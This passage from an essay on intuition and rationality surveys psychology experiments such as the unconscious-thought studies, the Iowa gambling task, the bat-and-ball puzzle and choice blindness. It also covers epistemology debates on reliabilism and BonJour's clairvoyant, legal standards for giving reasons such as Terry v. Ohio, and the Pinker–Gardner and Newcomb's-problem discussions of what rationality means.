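None of this yet concerns intuition, because people can apply the take-the-best rule with a pencil. Gigerenzer connects such rules to intuition by arguing that one person may use a rule consciously and another unconsciously, as beginners and professionals do with the outfielder's rule. He also recommends that experienced people choose the first option that comes to mind. In one study he relies on, handball players watched ten-second clips of top matches and, when the picture froze, said at once what they would do. They then had another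 45 seconds to study the picture. They changed their minds in about 40 per cent of cases, and on the whole their first choices were better. In the chess experiments, however, even strong players improved on their first ideas. The results might differ because a handball player can usually see everything that matters at a glance, while a chess player has to work out what happens several moves later.

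If a rule gives equally good answers whether or not the person is aware of using it, consciousness isn't what makes the answers good. That removes one reason for holding the narrow view but doesn't refute it. Peirce objected that someone who applies a rule without understanding it will keep applying it where it doesn't fit. Gigerenzer accepts that every simple rule works in some environments and fails in others, so the person, or some process in them, still has to choose the right one.

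### Leaving it to the unconscious

Some psychologists have claimed that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought for complicated choices. In a 2006 experiment, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues told people about four imaginary cars. Some heard four facts about each car, such as its mileage or legroom, and others heard twelve. They then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams before choosing one. With four facts, those who had thought about the cars chose better. With twelve, about 60 per cent of those who had solved anagrams picked the car with the most good features, compared with about 25 per cent of those who had thought about the cars, which is the rate expected from guessing.

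Dijksterhuis's explanation was that consciousness can hold only a few items at once, while the unconscious has much more capacity and weighs them better. News reports advised people to stop agonising over difficult decisions.

Acker, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (2008), repeated the experiment with 98 Australian students and found no such advantage, and found little evidence for one in the 17 experiments then available. A later analysis by supporters of the theory found a modest average benefit, which they thought depended on details such as how the researchers presented the facts and which puzzle they used as a distraction.

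Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, built an experiment to meet all the conditions that supporters of the unconscious thought effect considered favourable. They tested 399 students, many times more than most earlier studies. Each student made one choice after thinking and one after a word-search puzzle, so the comparison did not depend on who was in which group. The best car or flat had nine good features out of twelve, two others had six, and the worst had three. Students chose no better after the puzzle. When Nieuwenstein and colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments, they found that the significant benefits came from small ones, as one would expect if they were flukes. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) also reported inconsistent results from attempts to show that doctors diagnose better after a distraction.

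The test was also unfair to the participants who deliberated. The facts appeared one at a time and then disappeared, so these participants had to work from memory, whereas outside the laboratory they could have made a list.

These failures are not evidence against trained intuition. The participants had no experience of choosing between these cars, so on Kahneman and Klein's conditions there was no reason to expect their intuitions to be good. The failures also don't count against the broad view, on which some unconscious processes exercise the same capacity as conscious ones but need not be better at it.

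The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks challenge the broad view. In 2014 they reviewed the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions and found most of it weak. In a chapter from a later book, published as the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they deny that any thinking goes on below awareness. They accept Simon's account of intuition and conclude from it that intuition isn't an unconscious process. On their account, when you see a clear sky, remember that clear skies rarely bring rain, and leave the umbrella at home, you aren't aware of any steps in between because there are none.

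In some well-known studies, thinking seemed to make judgements worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams and rate them. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated with those of trained experts at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Many readers concluded that people's true reasons are unconscious and inaccessible to them. Newell and Shanks point out that the students who wrote down reasons then gave ratings that closely matched those reasons. These students also had to remember five jams at once, and they may simply have ended up with different preferences.

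This warning against imagining a second, unconscious thinker is sensible, but it doesn't fit every case. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first say which signs they were going by, and the officer in the burning house couldn't say what the heat and the quiet meant. Newell and Shanks might answer that "this baby looks wrong" and "something is off here" were conscious grounds, and nothing more was needed. But the baby looked wrong because of particular signs, and some process in the nurse had to put them together. Even if that process is called recognition rather than thinking, the broad view requires only that the signs counted in favour of her judgement and that the judgement depended on them.

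### Four decks of cards

A 1997 gambling experiment combines the dispute's two standard examples, because it seemed to show that the nervous system's involuntary responses help people judge. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa asked players to turn over cards from four decks. Every card paid play money, but some also carried a penalty. Two decks paid $100 a card but left the player $250 worse off after ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and left the player $250 better off after ten.

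The researchers stopped the game from time to time to ask the players what they knew about it. The ten healthy players began to favour the good decks before they could explain which were good. By then, they had also begun to sweat very slightly whenever they were about to choose a bad deck. Six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes never sweated in advance and kept choosing the bad decks, some even after they had worked out that those decks were bad. Damasio concluded that bodily signals learned from the results of earlier choices steer people towards good choices before they consciously know why.

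This result would appeal to someone who holds the widest view, since sweating is as involuntary as digestion. But the researchers had asked very open questions, such as what the players could tell them about the game, and players may know more than they think to mention. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland ran the game again with detailed questions. They asked players to rate each deck, estimate their average win or loss from it, and say which deck they would pick if they had to stick with one. Those who played well nearly always knew enough to justify their play. Some knew which decks were best and still did not choose them consistently.

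The sweating may reflect how much is at stake on the next card rather than be a sign that a deck is bad. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks.

Bechara and colleagues reasonably replied that a player's conscious knowledge isn't necessarily what guides her, and they pointed to the patients who knew better and still chose badly. The detailed questions may also have made players notice things they would otherwise have missed. Still, the experiment is no longer good evidence that people learn which decks are best before they are aware of it. It is less informative about deliberation, because a player can know that a deck is bad when it has just cost her a lot of money, without having stopped to think about it.

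### The price of a ball

Many people would accept all of this and still think that logic and arithmetic need slow thought. They often cite a puzzle that Shane Frederick made famous. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did around 90 per cent at some less selective universities. The usual explanation was that intuition supplies the wrong answer and that those who get it right have stopped to correct it.

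The psychologist Wim De Neys has spent years testing that explanation. In experiments published in 2019, Bence Bago and De Neys asked people to answer each problem twice. People first had to answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little room for deliberation. They could then think for as long as they liked and answer again. Most people were wrong both times, but many of those who were right in the end had been right the first time and had not needed to correct themselves.

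Even people who say ten cents seem to sense that something is wrong. They are less confident than when they answer a version without the trap, in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 and the magazine costs $2.

In 2020 Matthieu Raoelison, Valerie Thompson and De Neys found that people who did well on tests of cognitive ability differed from others more in how often their first answer was right than in how often they corrected a wrong one. In 2021 Esther Boissin and colleagues gave people who had got the puzzle wrong a short explanation, and many of them then answered similar puzzles correctly at the quick stage. These quick right answers seem to come from ordinary trained intuition, like knowing that eight fives are forty.

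Deliberation corrects mistaken intuitions less reliably than people assume. In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick published 59 studies of the bat-and-ball puzzle, with more than 72,000 participants. They tried many ways of getting people to reflect, but participants often still gave the wrong answer. Some stood by it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

So the speed of an answer is a poor guide to whether it follows from what the person knows. This supports the broad view against the claim that only the slow system uses logic. It is weaker evidence against philosophers such as Boghossian, who require reasoning to be conscious but not slow, since someone who sees in two seconds that the ball costs five cents may be fully aware of why.

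It is also uncertain how far quick intuitions respond to logic itself. When people are asked only whether an argument's conclusion is believable, they are slower and make more mistakes if the answer conflicts with whether the conclusion follows. Psychologists took this to mean that people pick up logical validity automatically. In 2022 Omid Ghasemi and colleagues tried arguments that only resemble valid ones, including some with the same form as the argument that Jane must have had a beer because there are none left. These interfered with people's answers just as much as valid arguments did. The quick response seems to depend on surface features that valid arguments usually have, as one would expect if it were recognition in Simon's sense, working from a cue that is reliable most of the time. Most of us probably have to stop and think to notice the flaw in the argument about Jane, which is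 that somebody else may have drunk the beers.

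## Can a judgement be rational if the person cannot say why?

A doctor's worry about a child can be worth acting on even if such worries are usually wrong, as long as she knows roughly how often they are right. But she may be unable to say what is wrong with this child, and people tend to think that someone who can't say why she believes something shouldn't believe it. Accuracy alone doesn't answer this objection. Someone who believes for no reason that the number of stars is even has a good chance of being right, but he shouldn't believe it. So philosophers also ask whether a belief is justified, meaning roughly that the person is entitled to hold it, whether or not it is true.

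### Two accounts of justification

Internalists hold that a person must be able to discover, by reflection, whatever justifies her belief. On this view, two people with the same grounds available to them are justified in the same beliefs, even if their brains or surroundings work differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives one argument for this view, which is that nobody can blame a person for relying on the grounds she has. The usual reply is that a blameless belief can still be unjustified. Even if nobody could blame the manager for his hidden prejudice about accents, his low opinion of the candidate would still be badly founded.

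Other internalists, including Feldman and Conee in *Internalism Defended*, require only that what justifies a belief be part of the person's mental life. The doctor's judgement might meet this requirement if the signs she registered without noticing are part of her mind. But Feldman and Conee take a person's ultimate evidence to be her experiences, and it is doubtful that she experienced signs she never noticed.

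Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know what the process is or that it is reliable. Alvin Goldman, who worked out the theory in 1979, pointed out that wishful thinking and guesswork mostly lead to false beliefs, while memory and good eyesight mostly lead to true ones. He left the required proportion of true beliefs vague, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that it must surely be well above half.

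Whether reliabilism supports the doctor's intuition depends on what she concludes from it. Her gut feelings are usually wrong, so if she concludes from one that the child is seriously ill, she is using a process that mostly produces false beliefs. If she concludes only that he is more likely to be ill than other children who look as well as he does, her conclusion may be reliable. Reliabilism can therefore justify her second look without justifying the diagnosis.

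The verdict also depends on how we describe the process. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this difficulty, known as the generality problem. A woman who sees a maple from her window on a sunny Tuesday is using vision, vision in good light and vision on a Tuesday, and these may not be equally reliable. Most people would probably call the process "vision" or "vision in good light", and some reliabilists think such everyday descriptions solve the problem. But people have no settled everyday way of sorting hunches. "A hunch" is an unreliable process, and "an experienced doctor's hunch about a feverish toddler" may be much more reliable. A fair description has to include at least the doctor's training and the subject of the hunch.

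### The clairvoyant at breakfast

In 1980 Laurence BonJour invented a man called Norman to show that reliability isn't enough to make a belief rational. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he or anyone else has this power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to believe this. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, he ought to notice that he has no way of knowing where the President is, and give up the belief as "an unfounded hunch".

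Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is in a similar position. During an operation, a surgeon secretly implants a device that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and believes it without checking a thermometer. Hardly anyone can tell the temperature so precisely, and he has no reason to think he is an exception.

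If Norman and Truetemp are not justified, the doctor seems not to be either, because her worry also comes from a process she can't observe. Reliabilists have tried to find something she has that the two men lack. Jack Lyons suggests that a belief of this kind is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. The doctor's ability to recognise illness would meet this condition, but Truetemp's implant would not. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines a species that has evolved clairvoyance, and one member who is born without it but acquires it an hour later through exposure to radioactive waste. He thinks her beliefs are just as justified as those of a cousin who was born with it.

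Goldman's own reply, that Norman does have evidence against being clairvoyant, is more convincing. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed himself forming beliefs he couldn't explain and found that they were true. This has never happened, so he has some reason to think he lacks the power. Beddor tests the reply on a clairvoyant baby, who believes that his father is in the kitchen and is too young to have noticed that clairvoyance is unusual. Beddor is inclined to call the baby's belief justified, which suggests that Norman's belief is undermined by his evidence that he isn't clairvoyant.

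The doctor has no such evidence against her worry, and she knows that experienced people often notice more than they can list. Suppose she has also recorded every such worry for ten years, and one in ten of the children she worried about turned out to be seriously ill, compared with one in several hundred of the rest. She still can't say what worries her about this child, but she can say why she trusts the feeling. Even an internalist should be satisfied, because she can call the record to mind. A colleague whose worries are equally reliable but who has never counted them has less evidence for trusting them, though he has heard what became of some of his patients. A newly qualified doctor may feel just as sure as either of them. He most resembles Norman, except that his hunches are probably unreliable.

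Amia Srinivasan describes a case that supports the opposite verdict from Norman's. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is polite and generous, but she leaves convinced that he is racist and can't recall anything he did to show it. He is racist, and she has picked up subtle cues without being aware of them. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified. Many readers will agree, but they have been told about the cues and Nour hasn't. Another guest might feel the same conviction about a host who was merely shy. An externalist, who thinks that facts outside a person's awareness can affect whether she is justified, will say that the two guests differ because only Nour responded to real signs of racism. Neither guest can use that difference to tell which position she is in, because she isn't aware of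 what caused her conviction.

### What chick sexers can say

The favourite real example in this debate is the chick sexer. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males within a day of hatching, and experts can tell them apart by glancing at the chick's rear end. These experts are said to have no idea how they do it, which has convinced some philosophers that people can know things they don't rationally believe. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports one expert's remark: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

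Expert chick sexers can explain more than the story suggests. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) observed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 pictures. It was a bead about the size of a pinhead, which bulges in males and is pointed or flat in females. They described this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Novices classified about 60.5 per cent of the pictures correctly before reading it and 84 per cent afterwards, while a group that got no instructions did not improve. Five professionals scored only 72 per cent, because the pictures showed rare and difficult types and, unlike a live chick, could not be prodded. After reading the sheet, the novices tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, so they were probably using much the same cue.

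A minute's reading doesn't replace the years it takes to learn the rare types. Still, the sexers are very different from Norman. Their supervisors checked their work during training. One hatchery in the 1960s paid them a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. The sexers sometimes settled a doubtful case by cutting the bird open. So a sexer who couldn't explain a decision still had a very good idea of how far to trust it.

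Horsey thinks the skill is no more peculiar than recognising a face. If people had to list their cues before they could rationally believe what they saw, they could rationally believe very little of it. But being unable to list them has a drawback. Birdwatchers can often identify a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", but they generally want confirmation. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came close, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail.

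### Against his better judgement

Someone who can't say why he is doing something may also be wrong about why he should do it. Nomy Arpaly emphasizes such cases in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). According to the summary on PhilArchive, she argues that people "act rationally without deliberation, and act irrationally with deliberation".

Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from the woman who owns him. After thinking it over, he decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he finds that he can't go through with it and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has behaved badly.

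Arpaly thinks Huck lied for a good reason, and not simply because his soft heart got the better of his principles. On the raft he has talked with Jim, heard his hopes and seen him homesick, and has come to treat Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. He lies because Jim is a person, which is an excellent reason not to hand him over. If he had been escorting a murderer who meant to kill again, he would presumably have told the men. Huck would not accept Arpaly's account, since he believes he had no good reason to lie.

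By Broome's standard, Huck is irrational because he believes he ought to turn Jim in but doesn't intend to. Arpaly can accept that Huck's belief and intention conflict. But it doesn't follow that Huck would have been more rational if he had rowed back and betrayed Jim, because he would then have been acting on a conclusion that took no account of the most important fact in front of him.

A follower of Kant might object that Huck was lucky, since he would have acted just as blindly on contempt for Jim if the journey had taught him that. But his deliberation depended on luck too, because he got its premises from the people who brought him up. The more troubling comparison is with the manager who marks down applicants for their accents, because he also responds to something he would disown if anyone pointed it out. Jim's humanity is a good reason and an accent is not, but neither Huck nor the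 manager could discover this difference by asking himself how he felt. Huck's example shows that an impulse a person doesn't endorse can be wiser than his considered opinion, but not how he could tell when it is.

### When fear changes a face

Susanna Siegel, who devised the case of the sudden disgust at pepperoni, argues in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017) that even the way things look to us can be rational or irrational. Suppose Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, her belief makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes his face as confirmation. Siegel's argument runs roughly like this:

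1. If Jill had become surer of Jack's anger without looking at him, merely because she already suspected it, her greater confidence would be badly founded.
2. In fact her suspicion affects how he looks to her, and how he looks makes her surer.
3. The detour through her eyes adds no evidence about Jack.
4. So his angry look supports her belief less than it would if his face alone had caused it, and her experience is itself open to criticism.

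Many philosophers would stop at step 4. They treat perceptual experience as the evidence from which reasoning starts, and evidence is neither rational nor irrational. An internalist can add that Jill doesn't know how her suspicion affects what she sees, so she is being sensible when she believes her eyes. She also can't make Jack's face look neutral by deciding that it must be, just as Peirce's observer couldn't stop seeing a green square. It is therefore hard to blame her for how Jack looks to her, though we can still say that her conclusion is poorly supported.

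In 2016 the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed studies in which beliefs or wishes seemed to alter what people saw, and argued that most of the results could be explained in other ways, such as by effects on judgement or memory. If they are right, Jack's face looked neutral to Jill and she misjudged it. Siegel's criticism would then apply to the judgement, which still came from a suspicion Jill was unaware of.

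The doctor should worry more about being swayed by irrelevant cues without noticing than about clairvoyants. If a mother's confident manner and good clothes make her child look healthier, the doctor will sincerely report that he looked well. The doctor's reassurance is badly founded, even though as far as she can tell she based it only on how the child looked.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

People who give their reasons fluently may be no better placed than people who can't give them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In an old experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he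 walked past, and most then found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them said this was what had helped, though that hint had been no use to anyone.

Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. In a shop, 52 people chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that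 it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements as an outsider might, by working out what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by looking inward.

They told readers that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. It is also unclear whether the shoppers were mistaken about their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the decision with its causes, and that looking inward might reveal the decision but not what caused it. Newell and Shanks make the related point that someone who goes along the row and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the last will end up choosing the pair on the right. "It seemed the best quality" is then a true account of why she chose it, and its position explains why it seemed so.

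Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no research programme was carrying on its experiments. In their own 2005 experiment, an experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. He then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen trials he used a conjuror's trick to hand over the face they had rejected. People noticed only about 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting everyone who said later that something had seemed odd. When asked for their reasons, those who hadn't noticed explained a choice they had never made, and some cited features that only the rejected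 face had, such as earrings.

The researchers called this choice blindness, and later found it in shoppers who had tasted jams and teas. The experiment shows that a person can sincerely give a reason that played no part in her choice, since she can't have chosen a face for earrings it didn't have. It is less clear that people do this when nobody is deceiving them. The participants had little at stake, trusted the experimenter, and may have described what they liked about the face in front of them. A doctor who sends a child to hospital because of a rash she has just examined is in a very different position.

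Even so, the findings make it harder to use the ability to state reasons as the test of a rational judgement. The manager who dislikes an accent can easily explain that the candidate lacked presence, so he will pass this test, while the neonatal nurse will fail it even though her judgement is the one that rests on evidence.

### Reasons for other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that people are good at producing justifications because that is largely what reasoning is for. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) they propose that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms for drawing conclusions without conscious steps, and that reason is the one that deals with reasons. Just as we see at a glance that a face is angry, we find "the streets are wet" a good reason for thinking that it rained. Even when someone thinks through a long argument, the support at each step simply strikes her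 as good or bad. Mercier and Sperber therefore place reason within intuition, rather than intuition within reason. This fits the regress argument well, because a person doesn't need a further argument to find a reason convincing.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reason evolved for two social tasks, justifying oneself to others and persuading them. This would explain why people are lazy and biased when they produce arguments but more demanding when they judge other people's. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, working with Johansson, Hall and Mercier, tested this idea with a version of the choice blindness trick. People solved some reasoning problems and gave their arguments, and the researchers then showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it. Discussion can also improve reasoning. In 1998 David Moshman and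 Molly Geil gave students a difficult logic puzzle in which they had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. About 9 per cent of the students who worked alone solved it, compared with about 75 per cent of the groups.

Critics object that people often reason without an audience. A walker who works out from the position of the sun that she has been going the wrong way isn't trying to persuade anybody, and such reasoning could easily have helped our ancestors survive. Mercier and Sperber can reply that she is using an ability that evolved for argument, much as pianists use fingers that evolved for other purposes. But it is hard to test which use came first, and the better performance of groups could also come from people catching each other's mistakes, even if reasoning evolved for solitary use. Mercier and Sperber's claim that people judge reasons intuitively doesn't depend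 on the evolutionary account and seems more secure.

Mercier and Sperber's theory also leaves the doctor's worry about the child outside reason. They count the worry as an inference, but not as reason, because she isn't considering any reasons as such. She starts to use reason when she wonders what to tell the parents. This brings them surprisingly close to the narrow view, although they think that what happens inside reason is intuitive too.

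People tend to favour deliberation over intuition, at least for difficult problems. In a 2025 study in *Communications Psychology*, De Neys and Raoelison found that people rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks, and that language models do the same. However, their own experiments had found that people who reason well often get the right answer immediately. In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, people who described someone with sound judgement mostly chose words such as "thoughtful" and "level-headed", and linked both "rational" and "reasonable" with "thoughtful" more than with "intuitive".

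People don't always prefer deliberation, however. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *Deciding to be authentic*, found that people favour intuition when a choice should be true to oneself. They also favour it for judging strangers, although *Intuitive Judgments of Strangers Are More Popular but Not More Accurate* (2026) reports that deliberate judgements are just as accurate. These preferences are evidence about which way of thinking people admire, and the case of strangers shows that it need not work better.

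### Who is owed an explanation

A woman who turns down a babysitter because something about him bothers her doesn't owe him an explanation. She may be unfair to him, but the decision is hers to make, and ignoring a sound intuition could have terrible consequences. Someone who uses power over other people, on their behalf or against their will, does owe them reasons, because they need to be able to challenge the decision and can't do so if it rests only on a feeling.

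A doctor can usually give a reason for her judgement without naming the sign that alarmed her. She can tell the parents that she has found nothing definite, but that she has learned to take this kind of unease seriously and would like to watch the child for four hours. The parents can weigh that reason, though it would not be enough to justify an operation. Explaining as much as she can also helps the colleague who takes over from her, who can examine the child but does not share her unease.

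American law draws a similar line for the police. In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with decades of experience on the same streets, noticed two men on a corner who, he later testified, "didn't look right" to him. He couldn't say precisely what had first caught his eye. He watched them take turns walking past the same shop window, about a dozen times in all, and confer after each trip. Suspecting that they were planning a robbery, he stopped them and found guns. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) the Supreme Court upheld the search, but only because he could point to "specific and articulable facts". A hunch would not have been enough to justify the search, but officers may still use one to decide whom to watch, as McFadden did.

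Requiring officers to give reasons works badly if they learn which words will satisfy the rule. In New York, police filled in a form for each person they stopped, and one of the reasons they ticked most often was "furtive movements", which could describe almost anyone who has noticed a police officer. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that the city's practice was unconstitutional. She relied partly on statistics from millions of stops, because these may reveal a bias that no single form shows. So an institution has to check its officers' record as well as their explanations to know whether their judgements are well founded.

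Some judges have acknowledged a gap between deciding and explaining. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, is said to have advised a colonial governor with no legal training to decide as he thought just but never to give his reasons, since the decision would probably be right and the reasons would certainly be wrong. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he waited for a hunch and then wrote an opinion to justify it. An opinion written this way is still useful. A judge who can't write a sound one may find that her hunch was mistaken, and the losing side can challenge her published reasons on appeal, even if they aren't what first persuaded her. She will also have to apply those reasons to later cases, even if she likes the results less.

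The same goes for public officials, and courts can sometimes reject a reason given merely for show. In 2019 the United States Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the national census. The government said it needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The Court found that this explanation appeared to have been "contrived" and did not match the evidence of how officials had made the decision, and it sent the matter back to them.

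## Is rationality a way of thinking or a way of getting good results?

Someone who calls the neonatal nurse more rational than the manager with the hidden prejudice probably means that her judgements tend to be right. But people also use "rational" to describe a way of thinking, such as setting out the evidence and drawing a conclusion from it, and by that standard the manager can seem more rational than the nurse. People who argue about the value of rationality often don't notice which meaning they have in mind.

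### Pinker and Gardner

In *Rationality* (2021), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker explains tools such as logic and probability and urges people to use them. The Harvard Gazette's *Enough with the quackery, Pinker says* (2021) presents the book as a response to conspiracy theories and declining belief in science. Howard Gardner, another Harvard psychologist, admires the book but argues in *Re Rationality* that it underplays religion, relationships and respect. He thinks that widening their circle of friends would be easier for most people than mastering Bayes' theorem, and would do humanity more good. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao could all reason but had no respect for people unlike themselves. He still wants his children and students to be as rational as possible, though he wouldn't much mind if they failed the four-card logic puzzle.

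Gardner's example of the dictators depends on the view that reason only finds the means to ends a person already has. On Arpaly's account of Huckleberry Finn, Jim's humanity is itself a reason not to betray him. Someone who agrees with her can say that the dictators ignored excellent reasons, and that respect for others is partly a matter of reasoning well.

Pinker replied in a tweet. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten in early 2022, took Pinker's point to be that people have to use rationality to argue against it. Alexander thought this was close to cheating, because Gardner can't believe that rationality is useless in every situation and so can consistently use it in an argument. The point also works against Pinker, because critics who use rationality to make their case would presumably go on using it if they won. Alexander therefore asked what the two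 sides could be disagreeing about, and tried out four meanings of "rationality".

### Calculation and its rivals

Perhaps rational people calculate, while their critics trust rules of thumb. This partly explains Gardner's essay. Communists reasoned their way to a theory that permitted oppression, and they would have done better to follow the simple rule that everyone deserves respect. A traditional rule may also contain what earlier generations learned, and following it can be safer than relying on a calculation you might get wrong.

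Alexander is sure that Pinker doesn't want people to calculate everything, and Pinker's own definition of rationality, the ability to use knowledge to attain goals, doesn't mention calculation. For example, it is sensible to delete an email from a Nigerian prince without estimating the expected value of sending him money, because this saves hours and avoids the risk that an arithmetic mistake will cost you your savings. A greater readiness to question rules may not set rationalists apart either, since Gardner, who is Jewish, probably doesn't keep all 613 commandments. Alexander concludes that everybody relies mostly on rules of thumb, and calculates when the rules conflict or a case is new.

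He then considers whether rationality might mean explicit argument as opposed to intuition. This fits a familiar stereotype, in which an atheist lists contradictions in the Bible and a believer answers that it just feels true. Alexander compares intuition to telling a dog from a cat. You might say that dogs are bigger, but a small dog and a large cat won't confuse you. (Computers, he noted in 2022, had recently learned to do this too.)

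Alexander's example of a doctor shows why argument can't simply replace intuition. An experienced doctor thinks a patient has an infection. She can give fifteen reasons for thinking so, but also ten for thinking a treatment caused the illness and forty for thinking it is an autoimmune disease. She finds the fifteen more convincing. A new doctor could write out the same list without knowing which reasons matter most. More time doesn't remove the need for intuition. Alexander had been following a debate about an elaborate mathematical forecast of progress in artificial intelligence, and although the participants were all very good at mathematics, they argued about which of the model's flaws felt more serious.

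Neither contrast separates rational people from irrational ones, since a sensible person uses argument, rules and intuition. Her rationality depends on how well she chooses among them.

### Two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, proposed judging any way of thinking by whether it works. *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009) explains that he had Newcomb's problem in mind. In this problem, a being who predicts people's choices correctly 99 times out of 100 shows you two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The being has already filled the boxes and left. Should you take only the opaque box, or both?

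Many philosophers say that you should take both boxes, because you will end up with $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Yet on average, people who take both get $11,000, and people who take only the opaque box get $990,000. Yudkowsky thinks that if someone you consider irrational predictably and repeatedly does better than you, you should reconsider what you call rational.

A defender of taking both boxes can answer that the being rewards irrational people, as an eccentric millionaire might pay people for believing that the earth is flat. The money would make the belief desirable to have, but no more reasonable. Yudkowsky replies that the being pays for a decision, and anyone is free to decide to take one box. The two cases do differ, since people can't believe something at will, but philosophers who recommend taking both boxes still think that the decision comes too late to affect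 the money.

The word "systematized" excludes luck. A man who spends his rent on lottery tickets and wins the jackpot has not acted rationally. Several readers of the post therefore wanted to define rationality by the results a person can expect. If your best information is that a blue box holds $100 and a red one is empty, it is rational to take the blue box even if the information turns out to be false. But if the man convinced himself that his ticket would probably win, he would expect larger winnings, and buying it would still be irrational. Anyone who judges choices by expected results therefore also needs a standard for well-founded beliefs. If that standard is only that the beliefs come from a method that usually produces true ones, BonJour's clairvoyant meets it.

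In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that how much you are winning is a sanity check on how rational you can claim to have been. This is easier to accept than defining rationality as getting good results, because it treats good results as evidence of rationality without making them all there is to it.

### Outcomes and procedures

Simon (1976), whose account of intuition as recognition Kahneman and Klein endorse, distinguishes these two senses of rationality in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. He calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits a person's goals in her circumstances, however she came to it, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". He thought economists had mostly studied whether people make suitable choices, and psychologists how they make them, and that this partly explained why the two professions so seldom learned from each other.

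Suppose you want the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Once you know the price of each food and the nutrients in it, there is only one substantively rational answer, and someone who finds it by chance has done as well as someone who calculated it.

People can also do worse by trying harder. In experiments that Simon describes, people try to predict each symbol in a random series that is 70 per cent X and 30 per cent 0. Someone who always guesses X will be right 70 per cent of the time. Most people look for a pattern and end up guessing X about 70 per cent of the time, so they are right in only about 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A bored participant who keeps pressing X because it is the nearest key will do better. His behaviour is substantively rational, but it would be odd to credit his reasoning for the result. The others do reason, but they look for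 a pattern in a series that has none.

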